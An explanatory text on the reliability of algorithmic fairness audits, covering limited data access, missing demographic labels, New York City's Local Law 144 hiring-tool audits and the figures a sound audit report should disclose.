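Outside auditors often have to work with whatever data an organization will release. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated the consequences with two datasets. One covered about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia, with a model predicting whether they would reoffend within three years. The other covered about 222,000 low-income people in New York State, with a model predicting whether they had public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the data, audited it on the rest, then repeated the audit with worse data.

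| What the auditor receives | When the audit was reliable | What made it unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of predictions and true outcomes for each group | Nearly always, even with random noise added for privacy | Heavy noise combined with a small sample |
| Individual records with the model's outputs | With complete records and a reasonably large sample | Samples under 1,000, missing inputs, synthetic data |
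| Individual records without the outputs | With the right type of model and enough data to retrain it | The same problems, and a smaller sample left for the audit |

The counts did well because a fairness measure such as an algorithm's $\Delta$ depends only on how many people in each group have each combination of $T$ and $Y^*$. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such counts to examine an algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But an auditor can't use counts to refit a predictor or investigate where a disparity comes from.

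Small samples of individual records could reverse the result. The parole model labelled Black people as likely reoffenders 7 percentage points more often than white people. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of samples of 500.

Missing inputs do no harm if the organization supplies the model's original outputs. If the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records, however, even one missing important input can make the results misleading, and large disparities tend to look smaller than they are. The estimates for the insurance model became unreliable after the researchers removed only its two or three least important inputs.

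Synthetic data, which imitate the statistical patterns of real records without describing real people, made every disparity look smaller. With one popular generator, the audits showed no gap between the groups even when the researchers had built in a large one.

An auditor without the model's outputs has to train a copy of the model and audit the copy, which uses up most of the data. In the parole example, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data to get results close to those of the full audit.

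Zaccour and colleagues gave their simulated auditors the true outcomes and each person's group. An auditor who has to predict either one would also face errors from that prediction.

### When group labels are incomplete

Auditors often don't know the race or sex of everyone in the data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) studied audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. The audits used American census data to predict outcomes such as income and employment. Hiding some or all of the group labels during training changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 54%. The new seed also changed which records were sampled, so the 54% measures the instability of the whole procedure, not just of the algorithms.

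With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60% of comparisons. However, some candidate methods then produced identical models, and the audit chose between them alphabetically. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 44%, again below the rate for simple reruns.

Tomar proposes nine disclosures to prevent such misreadings.

| Question | What the audit should disclose |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | All the candidate models, the rule for choosing between them, and which candidates make identical predictions |
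| How much of a change is noise? | How often results change between reruns with complete labels, how many labels are available, and whether some groups are missing more than others |
| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combined groups such as Black women, accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often a different group becomes the worst-served |

The advice to rerun the audit also applies when outcomes are predicted. If $\Delta$ moves by 2 points when only the random seed changes, a 2-point difference between two predictors may be due to the seed.

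Tomar hid labels only from the models and measured fairness with the complete set, so the study doesn't show that a measured gap stays accurate when labels are missing. Real auditors don't have the complete set, and some fill the blanks with inferred race, which introduces errors. In a dataset linking North Carolina voters to insurance records, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that these errors varied with the racial make-up and prosperity of the postcode, so they could hide a real disparity or create a false one.

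### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly "bias audit". The audit must report the selection rate for each sex, race and combination of the two, and the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For tools that score candidates, the share of each group scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. The law doesn't require evidence of who was qualified, so these audits measure raw gaps rather than $\Delta$.

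In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 audits they could find that were made public between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But the published ratios often left out many people, because 83% of the audits lacked data on race or sex for some applicants, and several lacked it for a large majority.

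The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom $s$ were selected, and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, the group's selection rate could be anywhere between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

Suppose a tool selected 200 of 400 Black applicants and 55% of white applicants, the group with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio is 0.50/0.55, or 0.91. If another 100 applicants didn't state their race, the Black selection rate could be as low as 40% (if all 100 were Black and none were selected) or as high as 60% (if all were Black and all were selected), so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.09. Among the published ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could do this calculation, 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question. If the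 unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which job the employer used the tool for. About 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other employers that use the same tool, so a published audit may contain little or nothing about the employer's own applicants.

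Pooling results across positions can conceal large gaps. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when positions were analyzed separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, after adjusting for the number of tests. Before that adjustment, positions with such a gap accounted for a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so these figures also have a missing-data problem.

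Neither the pooled nor the separate ratios show whether the software rejected qualified people. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Bana said that employers should occasionally advance a small random sample of the candidates the software would reject and track their performance. This would provide the true outcomes that the published audits lack.

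Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. They recommend a public archive of audits in a standard format, partly because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. In *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale predicted more aggressive enforcement by the responsible city department, whose work extends well beyond hiring.

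### What a report must state

An audit that uses predicted outcomes needs to include five statements that a reader can check. The examples come from the court that released 80% of group W and 70% of group B.

- **The comparison.** The audit compares release rates between groups among defendants with the same true outcome, averaged over outcomes.
- **Where the outcomes came from.** Court records supplied them for released defendants. For detained defendants, the auditor used a model trained on the released ones.
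- **Who is missing and why.** Outcomes are missing for 200 of 1,000 defendants in group W and 300 of 1,000 in group B, because judges detained them.
- **The assumption that identifies the disparity.** If released and detained defendants from the same group with the same file are equally risky, $\Delta$ is 9.5 points in favour of group W.
- **The range if the assumption fails.** Depending on what the detained defendants would have done, $\Delta$ could be anywhere from 1.8 to 12.6 points, before allowing for sampling error.
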